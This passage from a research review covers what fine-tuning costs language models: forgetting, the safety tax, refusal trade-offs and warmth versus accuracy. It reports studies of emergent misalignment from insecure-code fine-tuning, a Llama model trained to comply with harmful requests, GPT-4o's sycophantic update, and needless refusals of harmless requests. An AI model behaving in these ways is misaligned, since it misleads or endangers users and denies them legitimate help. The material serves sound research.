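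For Qwen, the main evidence is a change in "coupling" rather than in test scores. Coupling is the similarity between a model's internal activity on 16 reasoning prompts and on 16 truthfulness prompts. Amin reports that it rose from 0.025 in a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.830 in a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion. Similar activity does not show that the model is good at both reasoning and truthfulness. Amin also acknowledges that data selection was not the only change between the generations, so the comparison is not a controlled test.

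The paper's argument that wider models remove the tax has a similar weakness. Amin divides both scores by the model's width and finds that the results rise and fall together in all five model families tested. As Amin notes, dividing two scores by the same growing number can create such a correlation by itself.

The earlier comparison of DirectRefusal and SafeChain is more informative about the effect of data. The model was the same in both cases, so its size alone did not determine how large the tax was. The comparison does not show that the tax can be eliminated.

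### When the update is too small

Developers often save money by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A weight matrix is a grid of parameters inside the model. LoRA replaces each matrix $W$ with

$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $B$ and $A$ are the narrow matrices that developers train, $r$ is the rank and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 17 million parameters, but a rank-32 update to it has only about 262,000. A higher rank allows a more complex change.

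An update this small can run out of capacity even when the model has plenty to spare. Thinking Machines trained models on the Tülu 3 data at ranks from 1 to 512. High-rank updates learned as well as full fine-tuning, which changes every parameter. Low-rank updates kept up at first but then fell behind, generally sooner at lower ranks. This roughly fits the storage estimate. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a rank-1 update has 3 million parameters, which can store about 6 million bits, or 1% of the 470 million bits estimated for Tülu 3's examples. A rank-256 update has 700 million parameters and could store about three times the bits estimated for those examples.

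In reinforcement learning on mathematics, even rank 1 matched full fine-tuning. The training used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, which by the same reasoning supply only 320,000 bits. These experiments measured how well the models learned the new task but did not measure what they lost.

Limiting the size of an update might also change what kind of solution a model learns. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (Cundy, 2025) proposes this as an explanation for emergent misalignment. In this explanation, a model needs new task-specific features to write insecure code without changing in other ways. A low-rank update has little room for those features, but it can strengthen a malicious persona the model already has.

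The theory predicts that misalignment peaks at intermediate ranks. At very low ranks, the update could hardly change the model, while at high ranks it would have room for the narrow skill. Cundy fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on insecure code at 18 ranks between 2 and 512, with three runs at each. As rank increased, performance on new examples of insecure code improved steadily, while misalignment started low, peaked at around rank 50 and then declined.

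The peak fits the prediction, but the evidence is weak. Only about 2% of answers were misaligned, and two of the test questions produced most of the effect. Some misalignment also remained at high ranks. Above rank 192, Cundy had to store the model at lower precision to save memory, so the runs differed in more than rank. Models that learned the task better also tended to answer in code, which the grader often excluded as incoherent. This could have made misalignment appear to decline at high ranks.

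A very low rank does not always prevent misalignment either. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) draws on earlier work that produced misalignment with a rank-1 update. That update had a large scaling factor, so its low rank did not necessarily make the change weak.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, also tested full fine-tuning, which Cundy could not fit in memory. They trained the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code with rank-32 training and with full fine-tuning, four runs each. After rank-32 training, 3.4% of all answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning. Learning rates and hardware also differed, so the size of the update may not account for the whole gap. Still, this better supports Cundy's argument, because the fully fine-tuned models could learn the narrow task with almost no broad effect.

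The result depended on the data. After full fine-tuning on openly harmful medical advice, roughly 20% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, so allowing every parameter to change did not confine the misalignment to medical advice. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that insecure code is far from the persona, so a model uses the persona as a shortcut only when its update is too small to learn the code directly. For the medical advice, the persona seems to be part of a broader solution. Pushing the model away from it during training raised the misalignment rate from about 19% to 28%.

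Where the shortcut explanation holds, a larger update should help more than a larger model. But earlier research that Drake and Eberstadt cite found that low-rank updates usually preserve more of a model's old abilities than full fine-tuning does, so a developer who raises the rank to keep a new behaviour narrow may lose more of those abilities.

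## Is a lost ability erased or only hard to reach?

A model can lose an ability even when it has the capacity to keep it, as happened when training on Icelandic made a model worse at English. The most likely cause of such a loss is interference, in which an update can either overwrite what the model has stored or leave the information in place but stop the model from using it. A test score can fall by the same amount in both cases. The difference matters to developers because a hidden ability may return after very little training, while they would have to teach an erased one again.

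### How one training step affects another task

Suppose a developer takes one training step for task A. The step changes the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta-\eta g_A$, where $g_A$ is the gradient of A's loss and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. For any small movement $\Delta$, the loss on another task B changes by about $g_B\cdot\Delta$, its slope times the distance moved. Substituting $\Delta=-\eta g_A$ gives

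$$L_B(\theta-\eta g_A)-L_B(\theta)\approx-\eta\,(g_A\cdot g_B).$$

The dot product multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds the products. For example, a model might have two parameters, a learning rate of 0.01 and $g_A=(2,1)$.

| Relation between the tasks | $g_B$ | $g_A\cdot g_B$ | Change in B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | (1, 1) | 2 + 1 = 3 | −0.03 |
| Orthogonal (at right angles) | (1, −2) | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 |
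| Conflict | (−1, −1) | −2 − 1 = −3 | +0.03 |

A training step for A improves B when their gradients agree, makes B worse when they conflict, and has no first-order effect on B when they are orthogonal.

The formula works only for small steps. Once a model has learned B, B's loss is near a minimum and $g_B$ is almost zero, so the formula predicts hardly any harm from training on A. The harm then comes from curvature, the rate at which the slope itself changes. The next term in the approximation is $\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,g_A^\top H_B\,g_A$, where the matrix $H_B$ contains the curvatures of B's loss. If the curvature is 20 for the first parameter and zero otherwise, one step raises B's loss by 0.004, but ten steps in the same direction raise it by 0.4, because this harm grows with the square of the distance. An established ability can therefore seem safe early in training on A and decline quickly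 later.

### Spurious forgetting

A higher loss does not show whether the model still stores the information. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested this by training a model from scratch on statements about 100,000 invented people, such as each person's birthday, university and employer. Because the people were invented, the researchers knew exactly which facts the model had seen. They then taught it to answer questions about the same people, which required a new format but no new facts. Finally, they trained it on questions about 20,000 people it had never encountered.

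Accuracy on the original people dropped from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 of 62,500 steps in this last stage. The researchers then took checkpoints from throughout training, retrained each one briefly on questions about half of the original people, and tested it on the other half. This restored accuracy to nearly 100% just after the drop, and still to 96% at the end of the stage. The retraining data contained no facts about the people in the test, so the model must have kept those facts.

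The researchers call this spurious forgetting and attribute it to a loss of "task alignment", meaning the ability to apply stored knowledge to a particular task, not alignment with the developers' intentions. At the start of the last stage, the gradients for the old and new questions pointed in opposite directions, as in the conflicting case above. The first 150 steps changed the weights along much the same directions as the earlier question training, which suggests that these steps were undoing that training. Later steps changed the weights along different directions.

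These changes seemed to start in the lower layers, which process the text first. Freezing seven of those layers and the input embeddings, and stopping training once accuracy on the new people passed 99%, raised final accuracy on the original people from 11% to 44%. Apart from replaying old data, no other tested method exceeded 23% while keeping accuracy on the new people above 99%. But brief retraining restored accuracy on the original people to 96%, so freezing prevented only part of the avoidable loss.

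Zheng and colleagues trained a Llama chat model on ten examples that told it to be absolutely obedient, after which it complied with 99.8% of harmful requests. When they froze six lower layers during this training, it complied with only 1.15%. But freezing can also get in the way of new learning. In a separate test of editing facts in a model, freezing six layers lowered the success rate from 62% to 51%.

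### Collapse, recovery and erosion

In later experiments, old facts came back without retraining on old material. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, trained a small language model on two groups of 2,000 invented people, A and B. They split the possible answers to each question, such as where someone works, into two halves, and drew group A's answers from one half and group B's from the other. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from B's half.

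Recall of B's facts stayed mostly intact. Recall of A's facts went through three phases:

1. **Collapse:** recall dropped quickly, well before the model had learned the new facts.
2. **Recovery:** recall partly returned as the model learned the new facts, although A's facts never reappeared in training.
3. **Erosion:** recall then declined slowly and did not return.

When the new answers came from both halves, there was no collapse. Recall of A and B declined slowly and steadily instead.

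The researchers reproduced all three phases in a much simpler network that links keys to values. The key represents the question, such as where a particular person works, and the value is the answer. Each key is

$$k_i=\sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i,$$

where $\mu$ is common to all the facts, $e_i$ is specific to one fact, and $\alpha$ sets how much the keys have in common. In the language model, the shared part comes from wording such as "The hometown of [name] is", which stays the same whoever the question is about. The network turns each key into a hidden state, rescales it, and uses it to choose an answer.

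The shared part of the keys causes the old facts to move together. When the network learns a new fact, it changes its weights in proportion to that fact's key. Since every key contains $\mu$, the change also affects the hidden states of facts that are not in the training data. The fact-specific parts are nearly orthogonal to one another and contribute little, so the hidden state $h_a$ of an old fact moves at roughly

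$$\frac{dh_a}{dt}\approx-\alpha\,\bar{\delta},$$

where $\bar{\delta}$ is the average gradient of the new facts' losses with respect to their own hidden states.

That average is large when the new answers are concentrated in one half of the possible answers. At the start of fine-tuning, the network spreads its guesses about new people over both halves, but every correct answer lies in B's half. The corrections therefore all push towards B's half, and they also shift the network's answers about A into that half. If the new answers come from both halves, the corrections largely cancel.

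Normalisation, which rescales every hidden state to the same length, first deepens the collapse and later reverses it. Suppose, for example, that a hidden state has a shared part of 0 and an individual part of 1. If training raises the shared part to 3 and the network rescales the state to length 1, the individual part shrinks to 0.32, although training didn't change it directly. At first this shrinking lowers the loss on the new facts, because their individual parts still point to wrong answers. Once the network has learned the new facts, those parts point to the right answers, and shrinking them raises the loss. Gradient descent therefore removes the shared shift, which makes A's facts readable again. Without normalisation, the shift stayed and A's facts never became readable again.

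Erosion comes from smaller changes that differ from fact to fact. These changes build up throughout fine-tuning, and undoing the shared shift does not remove them.

Palit and colleagues then checked this explanation in the small language model. They measured how fine-tuning had changed the scores for possible answers and subtracted the average change across A's facts about the same attribute. Subtracting this average removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. Higher learning rates deepened the collapse, so some of the forgetting developers see with aggressive training may be recoverable.

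#### Removing one direction

The researchers also tested OLMo 2 1B, a language model with ordinary pretraining, on 422 facts it already knew. They fine-tuned some copies on invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities and languages, and others on real products and their manufacturers. Recall of the old facts fell in both cases but recovered only in the copies trained on invented people. The researchers attribute this to product names, which hint at the kind of company that makes the product, so the shared direction kept helping the model choose an answer and training did not remove it.

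To reverse the collapse directly, they edited the weight updates, which are the differences between each weight matrix before and after fine-tuning. Singular value decomposition splits each update into simple patterns that each connect one input direction to one output direction, and ranks them by size. Subtracting only the largest pattern from each update restored most of the lost facts in both cases, while subtracting a random pattern of the same size made no difference.

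The edit also lowered recall of the new facts, but it did more than undo some of the training. Once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited version remembered more old facts than the unedited model did at the same accuracy on new ones. Because the edit used no examples of the old facts, this is good evidence that much of the old knowledge had survived.

### Recovery or relearning?

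Retraining is weaker evidence than such an edit when the examples could themselves teach the missing ability. That could not happen with the biographies, because a model cannot work out one invented person's birthday from another's, but it could happen with safety. After the obedience training, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model on ten harmful requests paired with refusals, and its safety score rose from 0% to about 99%. Ten examples might be enough to teach a general habit of refusing from scratch. The test also contains only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

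The same doubt applies to the 200 harmless examples that suppressed emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. One control would be to give the same retraining to a similar model that never had the ability. If that model needed far more examples to reach the same score, the first model had probably kept something from its earlier training. Testing the recovered model on different kinds of request would also help show whether the full ability had returned or only a narrow version of it.

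Most of the detailed evidence about mechanisms is about facts, which are easy to track because each has one right answer. It is less clear what a shared shift would look like for a skill like solving equations, which depends on many steps. Palit and colleagues call their simple network deliberately extreme and expect normalisation to produce a weaker recovery on real data. They also tested only one model with ordinary pretraining, and its two sets of new facts differed in other ways besides how predictable the answers were.

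### Why reinforcement learning often forgets less

The training method also seems to affect how much a model forgets. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, testing dozens of settings for each of three tasks, which were mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. At similar scores on the new task, reinforcement learning left performance on six older benchmarks nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it, most sharply after training on mathematics.

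To explain the gap, they measured how far each model's answers had moved from the original model's. Their measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence on prompts from the new task,

$$D=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\left[\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\pi$ the fine-tuned one, and $y$ a possible answer to prompt $x$.

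Suppose a question has two correct answers, to which the original model gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and one wrong answer with a probability of 0.1. If fine-tuning changes these to 0.66, 0.33 and 0.01, the KL divergence is 0.14. If it changes them to 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01, the divergence is 2.33. Both fine-tuned models are right 99% of the time, but the second has moved much further from the original.

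Reinforcement learning tends to find the nearby solution because it is on-policy, meaning the model learns from its own answers. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the dataset's answers, even if the model was already more likely to give other correct answers.

Shenfeld and colleagues first tested KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting on a small image network, where a curve based on it accounted for 96% of the variation. Measures of weight change accounted for 34% to 58%, and measures of change in internal activity for 52% to 55%. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%. The researchers also worked out which correct labels would change the image network's outputs least. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the choice of target answers mattered more than the algorithm.

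The researchers say they don't know why a larger divergence on the new task damages old abilities. The cause may be a shared shift like the one in the fact experiments, since training strongly towards new answers could also change the answers to old questions.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap between the methods in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Removing the usual drift penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference in most comparisons. Supervised fine-tuning caused much less forgetting when the model generated fresh training answers at the start of each pass through the data. This suggests that on-policy answers protect old abilities, even when they come from a slightly earlier version of the model.

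### How much of the gap comes from tuning?

A later study, *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026), attributes much of the reported forgetting to poorly chosen training settings. When Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on tool use, reducing the learning rate and batch size lowered the score on the new task by 1 point but preserved 9 points on older abilities. They also revisited the case in which Chen, Razin and colleagues had seen the most forgetting from supervised training. With different settings, supervised fine-tuning matched the gain from reinforcement learning and caused essentially no forgetting.

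The researchers mainly compared it with self-distillation, an on-policy method that learns from example answers. The model writes its own answer, and a copy that is also given the example answer guides it word by word. The researchers chose each method's settings by the sum of its gain on the new task and its average change across nine older abilities. These are the results in percentage points, with the tool-use losses calculated from the combined scores.

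| New task | Method | Gain on new task | Loss on older abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Supervised fine-tuning | 34.6 | 1.4 |
| Science | Self-distillation | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | Supervised fine-tuning | 28.5 | 2.7 |
| Tool use | Self-distillation | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| US bar exam | Supervised fine-tuning | 23.3 | 9.9 |
| US bar exam | Self-distillation | 26.7 | 5.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning was competitive with self-distillation on science and tool use but worse on the bar exam, where it gained 7.3 points to self-distillation's 18.5 when forgetting was limited to 3 points. Self-distillation also worked well over a wider range of learning rates. On-policy training therefore still seems to have an advantage, though a smaller and less consistent one than earlier comparisons suggested.

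These results are compatible with the link between KL divergence and forgetting, because a lower learning rate may preserve old abilities by keeping the divergence smaller. Joshi and colleagues found that how far the parameters moved did not predict severe forgetting, which agrees with the finding in *RL's Razor* that weight change is a poor predictor.

Their results also help address whether the lost abilities were erased. Most of the losses were in tests where the model had to write something, such as code, a mathematical solution or a refusal. Multiple-choice scores were much more stable. The model may have kept knowledge that it could no longer turn into a good answer, but the two kinds of test also covered different abilities, so testing the same ability in both formats would be more informative. The main findings were the same for a model with 14 billion parameters, which is further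 evidence that limited capacity alone does not explain the losses.

Other studies suggest that the training method is only part of the explanation. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared two models fine-tuned on answers from a larger Qwen model. The Gemma model lost a much broader range of abilities than the Qwen model, whose answers were probably more like the training data. On a graduate science test, the fine-tuned Qwen model even beat the models trained with reinforcement learning.

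In a small study, *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on science questions and then continued training it with reinforcement learning. The final model had a larger KL divergence from the original than the fine-tuned model did, but it kept more of its old abilities. It also kept about 68% of the attention heads (components that move information between words) that the original had used for the task, compared with 52% for the fine-tuned model. This is not a direct counterexample to *RL's Razor*, because the researchers measured KL divergence on older tasks, whereas *RL's Razor* measured it on the new task.

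#### When reinforcement learning forgets

Reinforcement learning can still cause serious losses, as InstructGPT's reading and translation scores showed. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) points to a limitation of the drift penalty that also appeared in InstructGPT. The penalty can protect an older task only if that task's prompts are similar enough to the current ones. The paper proves that the KL divergence on an older task's own prompts sets an upper bound on forgetting for that task, but developers may no longer have those prompts.

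A model can even get worse at problems in its own training set. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training (2026)* tracked 500 mathematics problems during reinforcement learning. The model kept improving on some, but losses on others increasingly offset those gains. The share of problems it could solve at least once in 32 attempts declined, and a rising average score can hide this kind of forgetting.

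### Predicting which abilities will suffer

Developers would benefit from knowing which abilities are at risk before they run a large set of tests. In *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, Jin and Ren (2025) fine-tuned models on different tasks and measured how much each model forgot of a set of earlier examples. They arranged the results in tables with one row for each new task and one column for each earlier example. These tables were often close to low-rank, meaning that a few simple patterns could reproduce most of the numbers.

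In the simplest case, every row is a multiple of the same pattern. Suppose training on one task raises the loss on three old examples by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. If another task raises the loss on the first example by 0.2, the pattern predicts increases of 0.4 and 0.8 on the other two. With more patterns, the prediction for task $i$ and example $j$ becomes

$$Z_{ij}\approx\sum_{k=1}^{r}u_{ik}v_{jk},$$

where $r$ is the number of patterns, $u_{ik}$ is how strongly the new task produces pattern $k$, and $v_{jk}$ is how sensitive the old example is to it. Filling in missing entries this way predicted forgetting better than earlier methods that used a language model to judge how tasks and examples were related in meaning. Jin and Ren then gave the examples most at risk more weight when replaying old data, which reduced forgetting. Their method predicts losses but does not explain what the patterns are.

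Joshi and colleagues found a similar pattern across whole benchmarks. In their science runs, most of the nine older abilities rose and fell together as the settings changed. They arrived at the same settings whether they tested all nine abilities or only general knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful prompts, including when they trained on tool use and the bar exam. Testing fewer abilities could save a lot of computing power, but it can miss an unusual loss, such as the drop in multilingual performance after legal training.

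#### Curvature and safety

A second approach predicts safety losses from the shape of the loss around the original model. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, start from the case in which a model has finished learning safe behaviour, so its safety gradient is zero and only curvature matters. For a small parameter change $\Delta\theta$, the loss of safety is approximately

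$$\frac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta,$$

where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly the model's answers to safety prompts change as its parameters move in each direction. In their experiments, a small number of directions accounted for most of this sensitivity.

If the gradient $g$ for a new task points partly along these sensitive directions, the model starts moving along them immediately. The distance grows in proportion to training time $t$, and the damage grows with $t^2$. If the gradient is orthogonal to them, the new task might seem harmless. But the gradient changes as the parameters move, so the path can bend:

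$$\theta(t)-\theta(0)\approx-t\,g+\frac{t^2}{2}(\nabla g)\,g.$$

The last term can move the model in the sensitive directions even when the initial gradient avoids them. The distance moved in those directions then grows with $t^2$ and the damage with at least $t^4$. Doubling the length of early training would multiply the damage by about 16, compared with 4 when the gradient overlaps with those directions from the start. This could explain why safety sometimes seems stable and then fails suddenly, and why a defence that checks only the initial gradient might not work.

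Springer and colleagues call this damage inevitable only under certain conditions, including a strong enough bend towards the sensitive directions. They could not measure the bend in real models because the calculation takes too much compute, so their experiments tested a simpler overlap score instead of the fourth-power law. The score estimates the damage by multiplying the actual weight changes by an approximation of $F$.

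They compared the score with another model's harmfulness ratings, from 1 to 5, of answers to 520 harmful requests. These are some of the ratings after full fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Summaries of conversations | 2.15 | 1.77 |
| 100 school mathematics problems | 3.42 | 1.38 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 |
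| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 |

The overlap score was clearly higher for the bad advice and openly harmful answers than for the harmless datasets. It was less accurate at predicting how harmful a particular dataset would make a model. The mathematics problems made Qwen nearly as harmful as the financial advice did, though their overlap was much lower. The score also failed to flag 100 ordinary instructions that raised harmfulness to about 3.7 in both models. These instructions had been chosen because their gradients resembled those of harmful data.

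With low-rank updates, the score did not clearly track harmfulness. Low-rank training on the mathematics problems left Llama's harmfulness essentially unchanged at 1.10, so harmless-looking data does not always damage safety. Computing the score also requires the weight changes from a finished fine-tuning run, so a developer could use it to decide which checkpoints need more safety testing, but not to reject a dataset before training on it.

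## Do the goals themselves conflict?

Interference damages abilities that a single model could have at the same time. But some goals may be incompatible, in which case neither gentler training nor a larger model would help.

A strict conflict arises when two graders want incompatible things from the same answer. Let $A_1(x)$ be the set of answers to prompt $x$ that one grader accepts, and $A_2(x)$ the set that the other accepts. The conflict is strict if

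$$A_1(x)\cap A_2(x)=\varnothing,$$

which means that no answer satisfies both. For example, no answer can pass one grader that accepts only a single word and another that requires a reason for every claim.

A conflict under uncertainty can produce similar scores for a different reason. A locksmith's apprentice and a burglar might both ask how to open the same lock. Each request has a right response, but the model cannot tell who is asking, so any fixed policy will be wrong for at least one of them. Better information about the user would resolve this conflict, but not a strict one.

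### Refusing harmful requests

Suppose a model gives every request a suspicion score and refuses those that score above a threshold $t$. Scores for harmless requests follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores for harmful requests follow the same distribution shifted up to a higher mean, $d$. The model then refuses a share $\Phi(d-t)$ of harmful requests and $\Phi(-t)$ of harmless ones, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$.

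| Separation $d$ | Threshold $t$ | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 2 | 0 | 98% | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 98% | 16% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 93% | 7% |

Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0 at a separation of 2 is a trade-off, because the model catches more harmful requests only by refusing half of the harmless ones. Raising the separation from 2 to 3 while keeping the threshold at 1 is progress, since the model then refuses 98% of harmful requests without refusing any more harmless ones. For any given separation, the possible thresholds form a Pareto front, and a larger separation moves the whole front outwards.

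Developers can estimate the separation from the share of harmful requests refused, $H$, and the share of harmless requests refused, $F$:

$$d=\Phi^{-1}(H)-\Phi^{-1}(F).$$

If two checkpoints differ in both refusal rates but have the same $d$, only the threshold has moved. This estimate assumes that the two distributions are roughly normal with equal spread and that both checkpoints are tested on the same requests. Tülu 3's later training seems to have at least partly raised the threshold, since the model fell for more trick prompts but did better on XSTest, which penalises needless refusals. But XSTest combines harmful and harmless prompts in one score, so it cannot show whether the separation also changed. The reasoning losses in the *Safety Tax* experiments are different, because the safety training was not meant to make those models refuse mathematics problems.

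The best threshold depends on how common harmful requests are and how much damage each kind of mistake does. Suppose 100 out of every 10,000 requests are harmful. At a separation of 2, lowering the threshold from 1 to 0 catches about 14 more harmful requests and refuses about 3,400 more harmless ones.

The example also suggests that an apparent conflict between goals may only reflect the model's current inability to tell cases apart, if getting better at this improves the trade-off. A poor grader could also make two goals seem to conflict when only their imperfect measures do. Developers should then check how well the model distinguishes cases, and how good their graders are, before concluding that the goals themselves conflict.

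### How rewards set the balance

In reinforcement learning, developers often add several rewards together, each multiplied by a weight. The weights determine which point on the Pareto front scores highest. Suppose the best achievable combinations of accuracy $a$ and agreeableness $g$ lie on the quarter circle $a^2+g^2=1$. The reward $w_a a+w_g g$ is then highest at

$$(a,g)=\frac{(w_a,\,w_g)}{\sqrt{w_a^2+w_g^2}}.$$

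If the developers' main reward is $a+0.25g$, the best point has an accuracy of 0.97 and an agreeableness of 0.24. They then add a reward for user approval, $0.2a+g$, with a weight of 0.5. The total becomes $1.1a+0.75g$, and the best point moves to an accuracy of 0.83 and an agreeableness of 0.56. Accuracy falls even though the main reward hasn't changed and the new reward also gives some credit for accuracy.

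The shift can be much more abrupt if the front has a dent. No weighted sum selects a point inside the dent, so a small change in the weights can move the best point from one side to the other. Real training may also stop well short of the front, in which case a new reward that supplies missing information, such as complaints about wrong answers, could improve both accuracy and agreeableness.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

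OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a new reward upset such a balance. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model much more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later.

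The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

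The update generally did well on the standard evaluations and in an A/B test with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the evaluations that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company released the update based on the user results and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a weak safeguard because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. An update that won approval through flattery could do well on both the new reward and the test. This supports the objection about poor graders, since approval is only a rough measure of whether an answer helped. The evidence is not strong, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish scores or a comparison that removed the changes one at a time.

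In *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, Jessica Hullman (2025) doubts that better evaluation can end what she also calls a whack-a-mole game. Every new kind of feedback may require developers to recheck the whole model, and people's judgements of what personality suits a model may be unstable and a poor guide to risk. The standards can also change with use. OpenAI says that people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. A grader for sycophancy would have helped in April 2025, but it would need revision as people found new uses for the model.

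### Does warmth cost accuracy?

Developers often want a model to be friendly without being sycophantic. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether training for warmth alone causes errors. They took 1,617 of people's conversations with ChatGPT and used GPT-4o to rewrite the replies in a warmer tone while keeping the content. They then fine-tuned five models, ranging from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations.

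The warm models made more mistakes on all four tests. Error rates rose by 8.6 points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on general trivia. After adjusting for differences between models and tests, the average increase was 7.4 points. It was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, for example by asking for the capital of France and suggesting London. The gap between warm and original models was 11.9 points when users mentioned feeling sad, but 5.2 when they expressed admiration for the model.

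Ibrahim and colleagues tested possible causes of the increase in errors. Most of the models had not lost general ability, since scores on MMLU and GSM8K barely changed except for an 8.6-point drop on MMLU in the smallest model. Controlling for the warm models' shorter answers reduced the average increase only to 7.0 points. As a control, they fine-tuned three of the larger models on the same conversations with replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than those of the originals. The control is less exact for GPT-4o because its cold version needed a lower learning rate.

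Shi, Mehreen and colleagues dispute this explanation in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026). They fine-tuned three models with about 8 billion parameters on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection. One version of the conversations kept the original replies, another made every reply warm, and a third matched the tone to the topic. The table gives the average change in points across the trivia, misconception and medical tests that both studies used.

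| Model | Original replies | Always warm | Tone matched to topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | −4.3 | −6.0 | −3.7 |
| Qwen3 | −5.7 | −6.3 | −5.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −9.0 | −5.3 | −8.0 |
| Average | −6.3 | −5.9 | −5.8 |

On these tests, training on the original replies lowered scores as much as training on warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the drop to a mismatch between the long conversations in the training data and the single questions in the tests.

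The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. The cold control used only the larger models, while Shi and colleagues fine-tuned only small ones, whose performance may drop more after any fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues also used multiple-choice versions of the misconception and medical tests, where tone has little chance to affect the answer. MMLU is multiple-choice too, and most of the warm models in the earlier study did as well on it as the originals.

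Other results from Shi and colleagues suggest that warmth itself can reduce performance. When they instructed GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every answer, its trivia score fell from 73.2% to 62.0%. Forgetting cannot explain the drop, because a prompt does not change the model's weights, but the test requires an exact match, so extra words may have lowered the score. An instruction to be warm about feelings and direct about facts gave the best trivia score of the eight prompts tested.

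The researchers also built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests. One version used a warm tone throughout, and the other used it only for emotional support. On a 125-question test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, the selective version led to higher honesty scores than the warm version for Llama (42% vs. 27%), Qwen (51% vs. 22%) and DeepSeek (62% vs. 55%), though the DeepSeek difference could be due to chance. But the warm version led to higher empathy scores in nearly every comparison, so matching the tone to the topic did not give the best results for both honesty and empathy.

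Warmth and honesty do not strictly conflict. If a sad user says that the Earth is flat, a model can sympathise and still explain that it is round. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models learn from human conversations to link warmth with avoiding disagreement, and propose training on replies that are both warm and honest, such as those of skilled therapists. Nobody has yet shown that this would fully preserve both qualities. Emotional language can also make it harder for a model to tell what a user needs. When Shi and colleagues added such language to medical questions, the original Llama model's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes recommended crisis support instead of answering.

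### Contradictions in published rules

Some AI companies guide training with published specifications, which set out how their models should behave. If two rules in a specification contradict each other, the goals could conflict before training begins.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for contradictions. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models express in use, and had language models write requests that put the two values in each pair into conflict. In one request, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to cloud computing will save 50%. More than 410,000 requests remained after filtering.

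Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0, for an answer that strongly opposed a value, to 6, for one that strongly favoured it. The researchers scored the answers on this scale and measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the scores across models. In a varied set of 300,000 requests, the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000.

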